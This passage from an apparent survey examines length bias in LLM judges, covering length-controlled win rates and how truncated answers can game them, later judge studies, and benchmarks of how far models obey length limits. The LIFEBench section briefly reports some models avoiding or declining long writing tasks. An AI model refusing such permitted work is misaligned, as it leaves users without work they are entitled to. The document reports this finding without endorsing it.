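After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length gap to zero and recalculate the probability for every instruction. They then average the new probabilities to get the length-controlled win rate.

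Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Without the instruction term, the sum is −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, which gives the model a 55% chance of winning. With the length gap set to zero, only −0.4 remains and the chance falls to 40%, so the model looked slightly better than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

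The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline changes a score of 40% to 60%.

### What the correction changed

The table gives win rates for four models under each length instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied much less after correction for length, from 41.9% to 51.6%.

| Model | Concise: raw, corrected | Ordinary: raw, corrected | Detailed: raw, corrected |
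|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 41.9% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 64.3%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 23.0% | 18.3%, 23.7% | 24.6%, 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%, 21.6% | 15.8%, 30.2% | 23.2%, 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 18.2% | 15.7%, 25.3% | 24.4%, 30.3% |

The correction removed nearly all of the variation for Mixtral, but for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 it only reduced the gap between concise and detailed answers from 13.8 percentage points to 12.2. The gap also shrank relative to the model's score, which had roughly doubled.

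Controlling for length also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose 20 places, while a Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were 28% longer, fell eight. The largest falls were among open models with preference training, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with developers having exploited the judge's length bias.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which is encouraging, but chance could still explain the rise. The comparison covers only 38 models, and a bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07. Arena's voters also favour longer answers, so a closer match with their ranking doesn't show that length should have no weight.

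*RM-Bench* (2024) found that policies gained more from AlpacaEval's length control if they were trained with reward models that were better at choosing a concise correct answer over a verbose incorrect one. But length control mostly helps models that write short answers, so part of this result may only show that those reward models produced terser policies.

### Gaming the correction

Correcting for length can create a new way to cheat. Suppose a model would do badly on 90 of 100 instructions, so its developer cuts those answers to a few characters and leaves the other ten at normal length. All 90 short answers lose and six of the other ten win, for a raw win rate of 6%. Because the model wins 60% of the time at normal length and never when its answers are short, the regression attributes the losses to length. It then sets the length gap to zero and predicts a 60% win rate on all 100 instructions.

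Dubois and colleagues tried a similar attack by truncating most of GPT-4's answers. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. They then added regularisation, a penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes as much as possible to the model's general strength and only the remainder to length. The length-controlled win rate for the truncated answers fell to 12.2%, and the scores of models whose answers had not been manipulated hardly changed.

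A win rate of 12.2% is still more than three times the raw figure. But every version of GPT-4 in the published results scored at least 30.2% with its ordinary answers, so this attack would have lowered its position.

Dubois and colleagues also compared their method with two simpler ones. The length-balanced win rate averages a model's win rate when its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate when its answer is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

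| Method | Correlation with Arena | Variation with length instructions | Gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

Length balancing is easy to exploit because a handful of good long answers can make up half of the score. Length normalisation was least affected by truncating answers, but its result can't be read as the chance of beating the baseline.

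### Longer answers can contain more information

Setting the length gap to zero makes sense if length is only a distraction. Hu and colleagues dispute this. They split the quality of an answer, as a judge sees it, into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with the answer's length. This amount is estimated with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of information content.

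To test the first part, they had GPT-4 write answers that were biased, illogical, self-contradictory, abusive or full of broad, unrelated details, with information mass close to that of its ordinary answers. All of them won much less than 50% of the time against the ordinary answers, including the ones full of unrelated details. Asking for relevant or logical answers raised the win rate. To test the second part, they asked for concise or comprehensive answers without mentioning any other quality. Information mass and win rate were both highest for the comprehensive answers and lowest for the concise ones.

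These experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 does more than count words, but weaker evidence that it rewards useful information. A paragraph about Jupiter's storms and diameter has more information than the word "Jupiter", but a judge that prefers the paragraph for that reason is still favouring text the user didn't ask for.

Extra length also stops helping beyond a certain point. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers in five length ranges, then compared each set with GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

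| Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 words | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 words | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 words | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 words | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The raw win rate rose with answer length up to about 700 words and then fell. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency, in very long answers.

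### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues use these five sets as references in their benchmark, AdapAlpaca. The judge compares a 150-word answer with a GPT-4 answer from the set of up to 200 words, and a 500-word answer with one from the 400-to-600-word set. Because the answers are already roughly equal in length, the benchmark doesn't need a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred if they were.

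AdapAlpaca, which has the judge compare answers of similar length, helps estimate how much of the gain from DPO comes from length. In three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, DPO lengthened answers by about 40% and raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points. On AdapAlpaca the gains were 3.2 to 7.0 points, or 68% to 84% as large. These percentages are approximate because the two benchmarks use different reference answers, but most of the improvement remained when the answers were similar in length.

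Length matching has problems of its own. The ranges are wide, so a 20-word answer can be compared with a 190-word reference. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that forcing a reference answer into a set length may change its meaning or quality. If a model writes 900 words for an instruction that needs one sentence, the reference it is compared with will probably be padded too.

### Whether the correction removes too much

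Hu and colleagues asked 25 technology workers who know about language models to vote on the same answers that the judge evaluated. The table gives the win rates for GPT-4's answers under three prompts: one asking for concise answers, one asking for detail, and a longer "quality enhancement" prompt asking for detail, relevance and logic.

| Measure | Concise | Detailed | Quality enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
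| Human votes, ordinary reference | 10.8% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| Judge, ordinary reference | 16.0% | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| Judge, length-controlled | 35.2% | 54.1% | 49.4% |
| Human votes, length-matched reference | 29.6% | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Judge, length-matched reference | 28.4% | 55.4% | 57.8% |

The length-controlled rate for concise answers is 24 points higher than the human rate, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the metric has inherent problems. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the voters saw a short answer beside a long one, whereas the length-controlled rate estimates what would happen if both were the same length.

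The human votes on length-matched answers are a better standard. Compared with them, the length-controlled rate is 5.6 points too high for concise answers and 9.5 points too low for the quality enhancement prompt. It scores answers from that prompt slightly below GPT-4's ordinary answers, although people preferred them to references of similar length. For two other models, the rate for concise answers is also too high, by 18 points for Llama 3 70B and 22 points for Qwen1.5 72B. Some of the difference for concise answers could be due to length, because they may still have been much shorter than their matched references. Even so, the errors follow the pattern expected if the regression removes the effect of useful content along with the effect of length.

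The voters also disliked short answers at least as much as the judge did. From the concise to the detailed answers, the win rate rose by 51 points with the human voters and by 50 with the judge. This fits poorly with the idea, supported by the Arena correlation, that length affects GPT-4 Turbo's judgments more than people's. However, the two groups of voters differ, and they made different comparisons. Arena's voters choose between different models' answers to the voters' own questions, whereas Hu and colleagues' voters compared versions of one model's answers to benchmark questions.

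In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still scored 8.1 points below its ordinary ones after the length correction. The judge may have kept some of its bias, or the shorter answers may have left out something useful. Two results suggest that missing content is at least part of the explanation. Asking for detail raised the corrected score by only 1.6 points, less than asking for concision lowered it. And when Hu and colleagues asked the same model to cover only the most crucial points, without telling it to keep all the necessary information, its corrected score was even lower, at 35.2%. Checking the concise answers for missing facts would test this more directly.

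*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises a separate objection, that the method relies on an assumption called positivity. To estimate how length affects a model's chance of winning, the regression needs both long and short answers from that model. A model whose answers are always long violates this assumption, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

If all of a model's answers are at least two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh in the regression formula lies between 0.96 and 1 for every instruction. This makes the length term nearly constant, so the regression can't separate it from the model term. Suppose the two terms add up to 0.2, which corresponds to a raw win rate of 55%. If the model term is 0.2 and the length term is zero, the corrected win rate is also 55%. If the model term is −0.6 and the length term is 0.8, the corrected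 rate is 35%. Both splits fit the data equally well, so the corrected rate depends on the penalty on large coefficients.

This may explain the odd figure for the longest answers in the table of five length ranges. From the set averaging 708 words to the set averaging 913, the raw win rate fell by 4 points and the length-controlled win rate fell by 18. Nearly all of the answers in the longest set must have been longer than the baseline's, so the regression's estimate of the win rate at equal length rests on little evidence. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests filling this kind of gap by prompting the model for some shorter or longer answers.

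Developers can still change the corrected score by choosing a response length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* used a Llama 3 8B model trained to follow length limits and varied the limit in its prompts. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of that variation may be legitimate, since an answer can be too short to be useful, but a six-point difference is enough to change a model's rank.

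### Length bias in more recent judges

AlpacaEval's judge dates from 2023, and newer judges differ widely. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longer answer in each pair by expanding the shorter one with elaboration meant to add no new facts. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1. If a judge never declares a tie, a score of 0.44 means it picks the longer answer 72% of the time.

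In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including the same five, on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairs of ordinary answers with human experts' choices between them. They calculated the correlation between the difference in length between the two answers and the judge's verdict.

| Judge | Bias score on expanded answers | Correlation on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
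| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

The first column suggests that three of the judges strongly prefer padding, while the second suggests no such preference in any of them. Both could be right, because one answer in an ordinary pair is usually better for reasons other than length, and the judge can decide on those. When two answers contain the same facts, a mild preference for length may decide the verdict by itself.

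There are reasons to be cautious about both sets of figures. In 16 of Soumik's 50 pairs, the answer that was meant to be longer came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored the pairs by actual length, so in those 16 the original counted as the longer answer, even though it wasn't padded. Claude's score of −0.12 reflects a margin of only six pairs. Soumik also writes in one summary sentence that every judge preferred shorter answers, but the paper's detailed results contradict this.

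Norman and colleagues' correlations, all below 0.011, are surprisingly small. Chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02 in either direction in a sample of 2,391 pairs. The judges also matched the experts' choice in 79% to 85% of non-tied pairs, so even a slight preference for longer answers among the experts should have shown up in the judges' verdicts. Someone should check the calculation independently before relying on it. Norman and colleagues warn that they used a single set of judging instructions, with the models' reasoning switched off, and that verbosity bias may not be solved in general.

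Judging instructions can change how much a judge favours padding. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step and score each answer on several criteria, Claude's bias score rose from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28. The same instructions, given with the answers in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human choices on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%. A change that makes a judge more accurate overall can therefore also make it favour padding more.

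None of the judges ignored content. Given a full answer of about 485 words and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, they chose the full one at least 88% of the time. Four of the five were most strongly biased towards formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 for preferring headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, and correcting for length alone would leave most of that bias.

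Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, so the five judges are no longer the newest. Norman and colleagues studied 21 judges, including models from early 2026 such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but did not run a padding test.

### Corrections in use in 2026

Arena still offers style control, and several of the 2026 reward model studies described earlier, including those by Fein, Lamparth and Shinoda and their colleagues, report AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. But Norman and colleagues recommend that people who validate LLM judges stop emphasizing verbosity bias under standard instructions. That advice seems premature given the results on padded answers.

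OpenAI uses a simpler correction for HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions. Graders check each answer against a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to satisfy one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) adjusts the score by a fixed amount for every 500 characters above or below 2,000:

adjusted score = score − penalty × (length − 2,000) / 500

OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated the penalty at 2.99 points on the main test, 3.92 on a harder subset, and 1.47 on a version for clinicians. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind ChatGPT for paying users since August, scored 52.1 on the main test with answers averaging 1,514 characters, and the adjustment raised its score to 55.0. The adjustment raised the score of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, from 50.9 to 51.4. The improvement between the two models was therefore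 1.2 points before adjustment and 3.6 after.

Changing a model's verbosity setting is an experiment, so it gives better evidence about the effect of length than comparing answers that happen to differ in length. But OpenAI acknowledges that the longer answers may also contain more useful advice, and the length penalty removes credit for that too. OpenAI publishes the raw score and average length beside each adjusted score, so readers can see how much the correction changes the result.

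A linear adjustment also gives strange results for answers much shorter or longer than 2,000 characters. On the harder subset, an empty answer would gain 15.7 points if the adjustment extended to zero characters, almost as much as the 17.8 points GPT-5.3 Instant scored before adjustment.

### Why a corrected score doesn't measure obedience

An assistant can do well on any of these evaluations and still ignore a request to be brief. Dubois and colleagues asked the tested model for concise answers, but the judge still compared answers to the same 805 instructions as before. When asked to be concise, GPT-4 Turbo lost 8.1 points on the length-corrected score. If it had ignored the request and written its usual answers, its score would have stayed at 50%.

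Length matching has the same limitation. If a model writes 900 words about Jupiter, AdapAlpaca compares them with another answer of 800 to 1,000 words, so the model isn't penalized for the excess. HealthBench applies the same 2,000-character reference point whether a user wants to know a single dose or wants a full explanation of a treatment. To test whether a model obeys the user, an evaluation has to compare the length of each answer with what the user asked for.

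## How far assistants shorten their answers when asked

Assistants usually write less when a user asks for brevity, but many of their answers are still longer than the request allows. Measuring this gap requires the lengths of the assistant's default answer, its answer after the request, and the shortest sufficient answer. None of the main studies measures all three, so the evidence has to come from several.

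### Default answers to simple questions

Borisov and colleagues compared default answers with the shortest sufficient ones. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 English prompts that need only a very short response. In 126 of them the user asks for a fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and in 118 for a command or a single line of code. The other 60, such as "ok", "42" or a row of dots, contain almost nothing to respond to, so the shortest sufficient reply is an acknowledgement or a request to clarify.

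Borisov and colleagues scored 76 models. They found each model's median excess, in characters, for each of three groups of prompts, then averaged the three medians to get an overall score. A score of 100 therefore means about 17 unneeded words in a typical reply. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Facts | Code and commands | Unclear messages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 14 | 18 | 22.7 |
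| GPT-4 | 28 | 81.5 | 44 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.5 | 21 | 190 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 217.5 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 48.5 | 395.5 | 57.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 257 | 334.5 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 283.5 | 285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 303 | 741 | 234.5 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,199.5 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the least excess of all 76 models, and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had the most. But the overall score exaggerates the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the best recent models. GPT-5.2's score is almost four times as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo's, mainly because of the unclear messages. When the whole message was "42", GPT-5.2 mentioned *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and invited the user to explain what they wanted. That is longer than "Could you clarify your question?", but some users would prefer it. On factual questions,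 GPT-5.2's median excess was about 50 characters, roughly the length added by answering in a full sentence instead of just "Jupiter".

Other models added much more. When asked for the command that shows the state of a Git repository, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the two words needed, "git status", then described what the command displays, made up sample output and listed several variations.

Newer models weren't reliably wordier. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21, so the date accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Some developers have made their later models less wordy. OpenAI's scores rose from 22.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 252.5 for GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 167.2 for GPT-4o, 100.7 for GPT-5 and 86.8 for GPT-5.2. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 scored 66.3, less than a twentieth of the score for GLM-4.5. Developers can apparently change a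 model's default wordiness within a few versions.

Turning on reasoning had no consistent effect on the length of the visible answer. It barely changed the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it halved the excess for DeepSeek V3.2 and tripled it for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus.

YapBench does not check whether answers are correct, because Borisov and colleagues considered the questions too easy to need it. A wrong one-word answer would therefore get a perfect score, and mistakes in extra text are penalized only for their length. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, then incorrectly added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger. The one-word answer would have been better for the user, but YapBench counts only the additional characters, not the error.

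Borisov and colleagues also sent the prompts without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to an assistant), so the same models may write more or less in a company's app. Most importantly, the researchers did not ask for brevity in any prompt, so the scores measure only default verbosity.

### A measure of what remains

A percentage reduction can overstate obedience, as the Jupiter example showed. The following ratio, defined here and not taken from any of the studies, counts only the excess:

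residual share = (length when asked − length needed) / (default length − length needed)

Suppose an assistant answers a question that needs only 30 words, writing 200 by default and 70 when asked to be brief. The default answer has 170 excess words and the shorter one has 40, so the residual share, the fraction of the excess that remains, is 40/170, or 24%. The assistant has cut its answer by 65% and removed 76% of the excess.

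A residual share of 0% means the assistant wrote exactly as much as the question needed, and 100% means the request had no effect. A negative value means the answer was shorter than the question needed.

The residual share depends heavily on how many words the answer needs, and people may disagree about that number. If the question in the example needs 60 words, the share falls to 7%, and if it needs only 10, the share rises to 32%. The ratio is also unstable when the default answer is already short. An assistant that goes from 35 words to 34 when 30 would do has a residual share of 80%, even though its answer is only four words too long. Reports should therefore give the excess in words beside the percentage.

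### Numerical limits

A numerical limit is easier to test because it sets a maximum length. In 2024, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* added limits to 802 instructions from AlpacaEval to make AlpacaEval-LI. Each prompt began by telling the model to answer in a given number of words "or less".

The limit for each instruction was the length of the shortest of the ordinary answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. The limits were therefore demanding but realistic, since a strong model had already met each one without being asked to.

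The researchers also counted how many answers would have broken the limits when the prompt didn't mention them. The table's last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how much stating the limit reduced the violation rate.

| Model | Mean words, no limit | Mean words, with limit | Over limit when not stated | Over limit when stated | Reduction in violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 277 | 187 | 77.1% | 49.3% | 36% |
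| Claude 3 Opus | 219 | 183 | 57.8% | 37.0% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 282 | 180 | 77.8% | 39.0% | 50% |
| Mistral Large | 223 | 158 | 49.7% | 17.6% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 302 | 154 | 84.2% | 10.2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 303 | 145 | 88.6% | 7.0% | 92% |

When given a length limit, GPT-4 Turbo shortened its answers by about a third but still exceeded the limit in almost half of them. Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, had the longest default answers in the table, yet it halved their length and exceeded the limit in only 7%. Default length and general ability are therefore both poor guides to whether a model will stay within a limit.

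Claude 3 Opus exceeded the length limit less often than GPT-4 Turbo, mainly because its default answers were shorter. The limits were based on answers from three models, including Claude 3 Opus, so its own default answer was often the limit. Stating the limit reduced violations by the same proportion for both models.

In a second test, the researchers added length limits to questions from MT-Bench, a smaller set that includes mathematics, coding and role-play. Llama 3 8B's violation rate rose to 20%, while GPT-4 Turbo's (44%) and Claude 3 Opus's (38%) stayed close to their earlier results.

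A violation rate doesn't show how far an answer exceeds the limit, because one extra word counts the same as a hundred. The researchers showed the size of the violations only in scatter plots and gave no average. They also counted contractions such as "I'd" as two words, so an answer that just met the limit by an ordinary count could fail. This can't explain the large differences between models, because the same count applied to all of them.

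Penalizing answers that broke the length limit reversed the ranking of Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. Every answer over the limit counted as a loss, and GPT-4 compared the others with the shortest of the three original answers. Llama 3 70B won 38.5% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo won 29.2%. On the ordinary AlpacaEval test, GPT-4 Turbo had led by 46.1% to 33.2%. Llama 3 70B was therefore the better choice for a user who needs an answer of at most 150 words.

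Tighter limits were much harder for some models. The researchers reduced every limit in steps to a tenth of its original length, which brought nearly all of them below 50 words. At that length, a Llama 2 model trained with ordinary DPO exceeded almost every limit. It had been unreliable even at the original lengths, so its result doesn't show how GPT-4 Turbo would have done. A version trained on examples with stated limits exceeded fewer than 10% of the limits at every step.

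### Short limits and long targets

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, measured the size of the errors as well as their number. They gave 26 models 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, covering questions, summaries, reasoning and creative writing. Each task came with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, or characters for the Chinese tasks. The prompt asked for exactly that length, at most that length or at least that length, which makes 10,800 requests per model. The error is

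deviation = (length of the answer − stated length) / stated length

An answer that meets the requested limit counts as zero, so the average shows how far a model overshoots on "at most" requests or falls short on "at least" requests.

| Model | At most 32 | At most 128 | At most 1,024 | At least 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0% | 0% | +1% | −12% |
| GPT-4o | +1% | +7% | 0% | −83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +5% | +3% | +5% | −14% |
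| GPT-4o mini | +13% | +10% | +2% | −84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +16% | +7% | 0% | −27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +93% | +28% | 0% | −72% |

Most of these models exceeded short limits only slightly on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet overshot the 32-word limit by an average of 16%, or about five words. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, averaging at least 30 words over the same limit. Answers within the limit count as zero in these averages, so the answers that exceeded it must have run over by more than the average.

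A few very long answers can also distort an average. With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overshot a 16-word limit by an average of 69%, but it scored 84.7 at that limit on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The formula Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used for that scale gives 100 points to any answer within the limit and about 14 to one twice as long as allowed. The 69% average and the 84.7 score can both be true only if most answers met the limit or nearly did, while a minority were several times too long.

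The models wrote too little when the target was long. When the prompt asked for at least 8,192 words, GPT-4o wrote about 1,400 on average, a shortfall of 83%. Its maximum output was 16,384 tokens, which is enough for 8,192 words of English, so the output limit doesn't explain the shortfall. At this length, more than 10% of answers on average avoided the task, for example by ending early or declining to write so much.

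Requests for an exact length produced some answers that were too long and others that were too short. For a target of 16 words, five of the 26 models averaged more than twice that length. For a target of 8,192 words, 15 models averaged less than half of it. A tendency to write as much as possible would not explain the short answers. The models seem instead to stay near a customary length, although writing 8,000 coherent words is also difficult.

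In AlpacaEval-LI, GPT-4 Turbo broke limits above 200 words especially often, whereas the models in LIFEBench overshot mainly on short limits. The results differ because the researchers chose the limits differently. AlpacaEval-LI uses a 300-word limit only where the shortest of three ordinary answers had 300 words, so the limit is still tight. LIFEBench applies every limit to every task, so a model can face a cap of 1,024 words on a question it would normally answer in 300.

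The overall scores for "at most" requests therefore overstate how well models shorten their answers. Nineteen of the 26 models scored above 90, but each score is an average over all ten limits, and most answers would have met several of those limits anyway. Only the results for the shortest limits are relevant to a user who wants a brief answer.

The published averages for each limit also combine Chinese and English instructions. Most models tended to write too much when the instructions were in Chinese, so overshoot in English alone may be smaller than the table suggests.

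GPT-4o and o3-mini kept to a 32-word limit almost perfectly. If a model of this kind writes 80 words when a user says "be brief", it can probably write a shorter answer but might have misinterpreted how short the user wanted it to be.

### Requests in words

A request such as "be concise" sets no length limit, so researchers have to decide what counts as obeying it. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, avoided most of this difficulty by using questions whose correct answers contain at most three words. They told 14 models to "generate as concisely as possible, use a single phrase if possible", and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose.

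The questions came from five datasets. Four required the model to find a fact in a long text, such as a research paper, a film script or a set of 30 documents, and the fifth tested academic knowledge. Zhang, Das and Zhang left out yes-or-no questions and chose tasks that were fairly difficult for the models.

Every model gave some verbose responses on every dataset. Averaged over the five datasets, the share of verbose responses ranged from 13.6% for Llama 3 70B to 74.2% for Mistral 7B. The average was 39.8% for the seven open models and 29% for the closed ones. Zhang, Das and Zhang highlight a GPT-4 figure of 50.4%, which Borisov and colleagues say applies to some tasks.

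The verbose responses that weren't fully correct fell into five types: vague answers, repetition of the question, lists of several possible answers, unnecessary detail and unnecessary formatting. One model was asked for the size of a dataset and replied "It is very large" when the correct answer was 3,029. Another was asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear and listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, apparently to improve its chances, when the correct answer was bunny costumes.

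Neither response is long. "It is very large" has four words, and its main problem is that it doesn't answer the question. The costume list has three words and presumably fails because the commas count as tokens. The test is so strict that "The planet is Jupiter" would also fail.

These rates therefore measure how often a model misses the shortest possible answer, not how much extra text it writes. Suppose the default answer has 60 words, the question needs only one word, and the model replies with four. The response counts as verbose, yet the residual share is only 5%. Zhang, Das and Zhang also have no default answers for comparison, so a model with a 50% failure rate may still have removed nearly all of its excess.

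Researchers found that models were less certain of their verbose responses, which may help explain the verbosity. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) is a better source on how much models shorten their answers, because it compares answers to the same problems with and without a request for brevity.

Hakim used 115 problems from standard tests of mathematics, science, reading and common sense. Seven models answered each problem three times, each time with a different prompt. The first prompt contained only the problem and any accompanying text, except that the reading test included a short answering instruction. The second asked for a brief answer, and the third asked for the answer alone. Hakim set no special length cap to enforce the requests, so any shortening came from the models' response to the prompt.

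| Prompt | Median answer, four larger models | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with no request for brevity | 197 tokens | – |
| Brief answer | 78 tokens | 60% |
| Answer only | 57 tokens | 71% |

A 60% reduction is much less than the brief prompts required. Of the 115 problems, 13 were mathematics problems with a limit of 50 words, 34 were reading questions with a limit of ten words, and 68 were multiple-choice questions whose prompt asked for the letter of the answer and one sentence of explanation. By Hakim's own conversion rate, 78 tokens is about 60 words, which is over even the 50-word limit.

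The third prompt asked for a letter, a number or a "yes" or "no", and its multiple-choice version included the word "ONLY" in capitals. Such an answer takes a few tokens at most, but the median response was 57 tokens long.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much excess length remained after each instruction. If a bare answer needs five tokens, the models kept (57 − 5) / (197 − 5), or 27%, of their excess when told to give nothing else. If a letter and one sentence of explanation need about 30 tokens, they kept 29% when asked to be brief. Both estimates use medians and an assumed length, so they could easily be off by ten percentage points, but they suggest that asking for brevity removed most, but not all, of the excess.

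The three smaller models shortened their answers by only 15% when asked to be brief. Hakim says the larger models shortened theirs more because they are more sensitive to the instruction. Larger models also had more to cut, since their ordinary answers on these problems averaged 202 tokens, compared with 127 for the smaller ones. Calculating the residual share would separate the two explanations, but that requires knowing how long a sufficient answer to each problem is.

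Leaving out text doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. The larger models solved 40.2% of the problems without a request for brevity and 66.5% with the brief prompt. But Hakim had selected these 115 problems from a pool of 1,485 because smaller models did better on them than larger ones. They probably include many cases in which a large model moved from the right answer to a wrong one as it kept writing, so the gain in accuracy and the amount of shortening may not be typical.

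It is also unclear which models took part, because Hakim's main text and appendix give different lists. The only DeepSeek model of the stated size in the full list is a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Such a model might well continue past the answer and start on another question, but that can't fully explain the median of 57 tokens. If Hakim pooled the answers of the four larger models, the base model supplied only a quarter of them, so at least a third of the other models' answers must also have reached 57 tokens.

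Hakim doesn't test worded requests separately from numerical ones. The brief prompts used a stated limit for some problems and a request for one sentence for others, and the published medians don't separate the two. So the experiment can't show whether "be brief" works better or worse than "use at most 50 words" on the same question.

### More recent models

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Among the tests that include a request for brevity, AlpacaEval-LI and *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* used models from 2024 or earlier, and Hakim's larger models were also from 2024 or earlier. Borisov and colleagues maintain an online leaderboard for new models, but it ranks default answers.

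Scores changed a lot between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2, and between GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7, so current assistants may not behave like their predecessors. The older violation rates are evidence that capable models can exceed a clear length limit, but they aren't estimates of how often current models do so.

In OpenAI's HealthBench results, described above, the length adjustment for GPT-5.5 Instant implies that its answers averaged about 1,900 characters, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's about a fifth shorter. These are default lengths, and the results don't show how either model responds when a patient asks for a one-sentence answer.

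Developers can also ask for short answers in the system prompt, as Anthropic did with Claude 3, but *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reported no known systematic evaluation of such prompts in 2024. YapBench tests models without a system prompt, so its scores can't show whether one would help.

A fairly small addition to YapBench would answer several of these questions. The benchmark already has each model's default answer and a shortest sufficient answer for each prompt, but it lacks the answers models give when asked to be brief. Researchers could collect these by sending the factual and coding prompts again, first with "be brief" and then with a numerical limit. They could then calculate the residual share for each kind of request on the same prompts and check whether the shorter answers were still correct.

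## Training and decoding that tie length to the request

A fixed penalty for every token shortens answers whether or not the user wants shorter ones. To follow a length request, a model has to learn that the same answer can suit one prompt and be too long for another.

### What ordinary comparisons leave out

Preference data rarely teach models to match a requested length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that the released datasets, including Anthropic's HH data and OpenAssistant, seem to contain few prompts that state a length. The unreleased data behind commercial assistants may contain more.

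Without such prompts, a reward model can fit its labels with scores that depend little on the prompt. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. If each pair appears with just one prompt, a score based on the answer alone could in principle match every label. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this point about reward models in general. Ordinary training widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, but the model may do this using only differences between the answers, even though a different prompt could reverse which is better.

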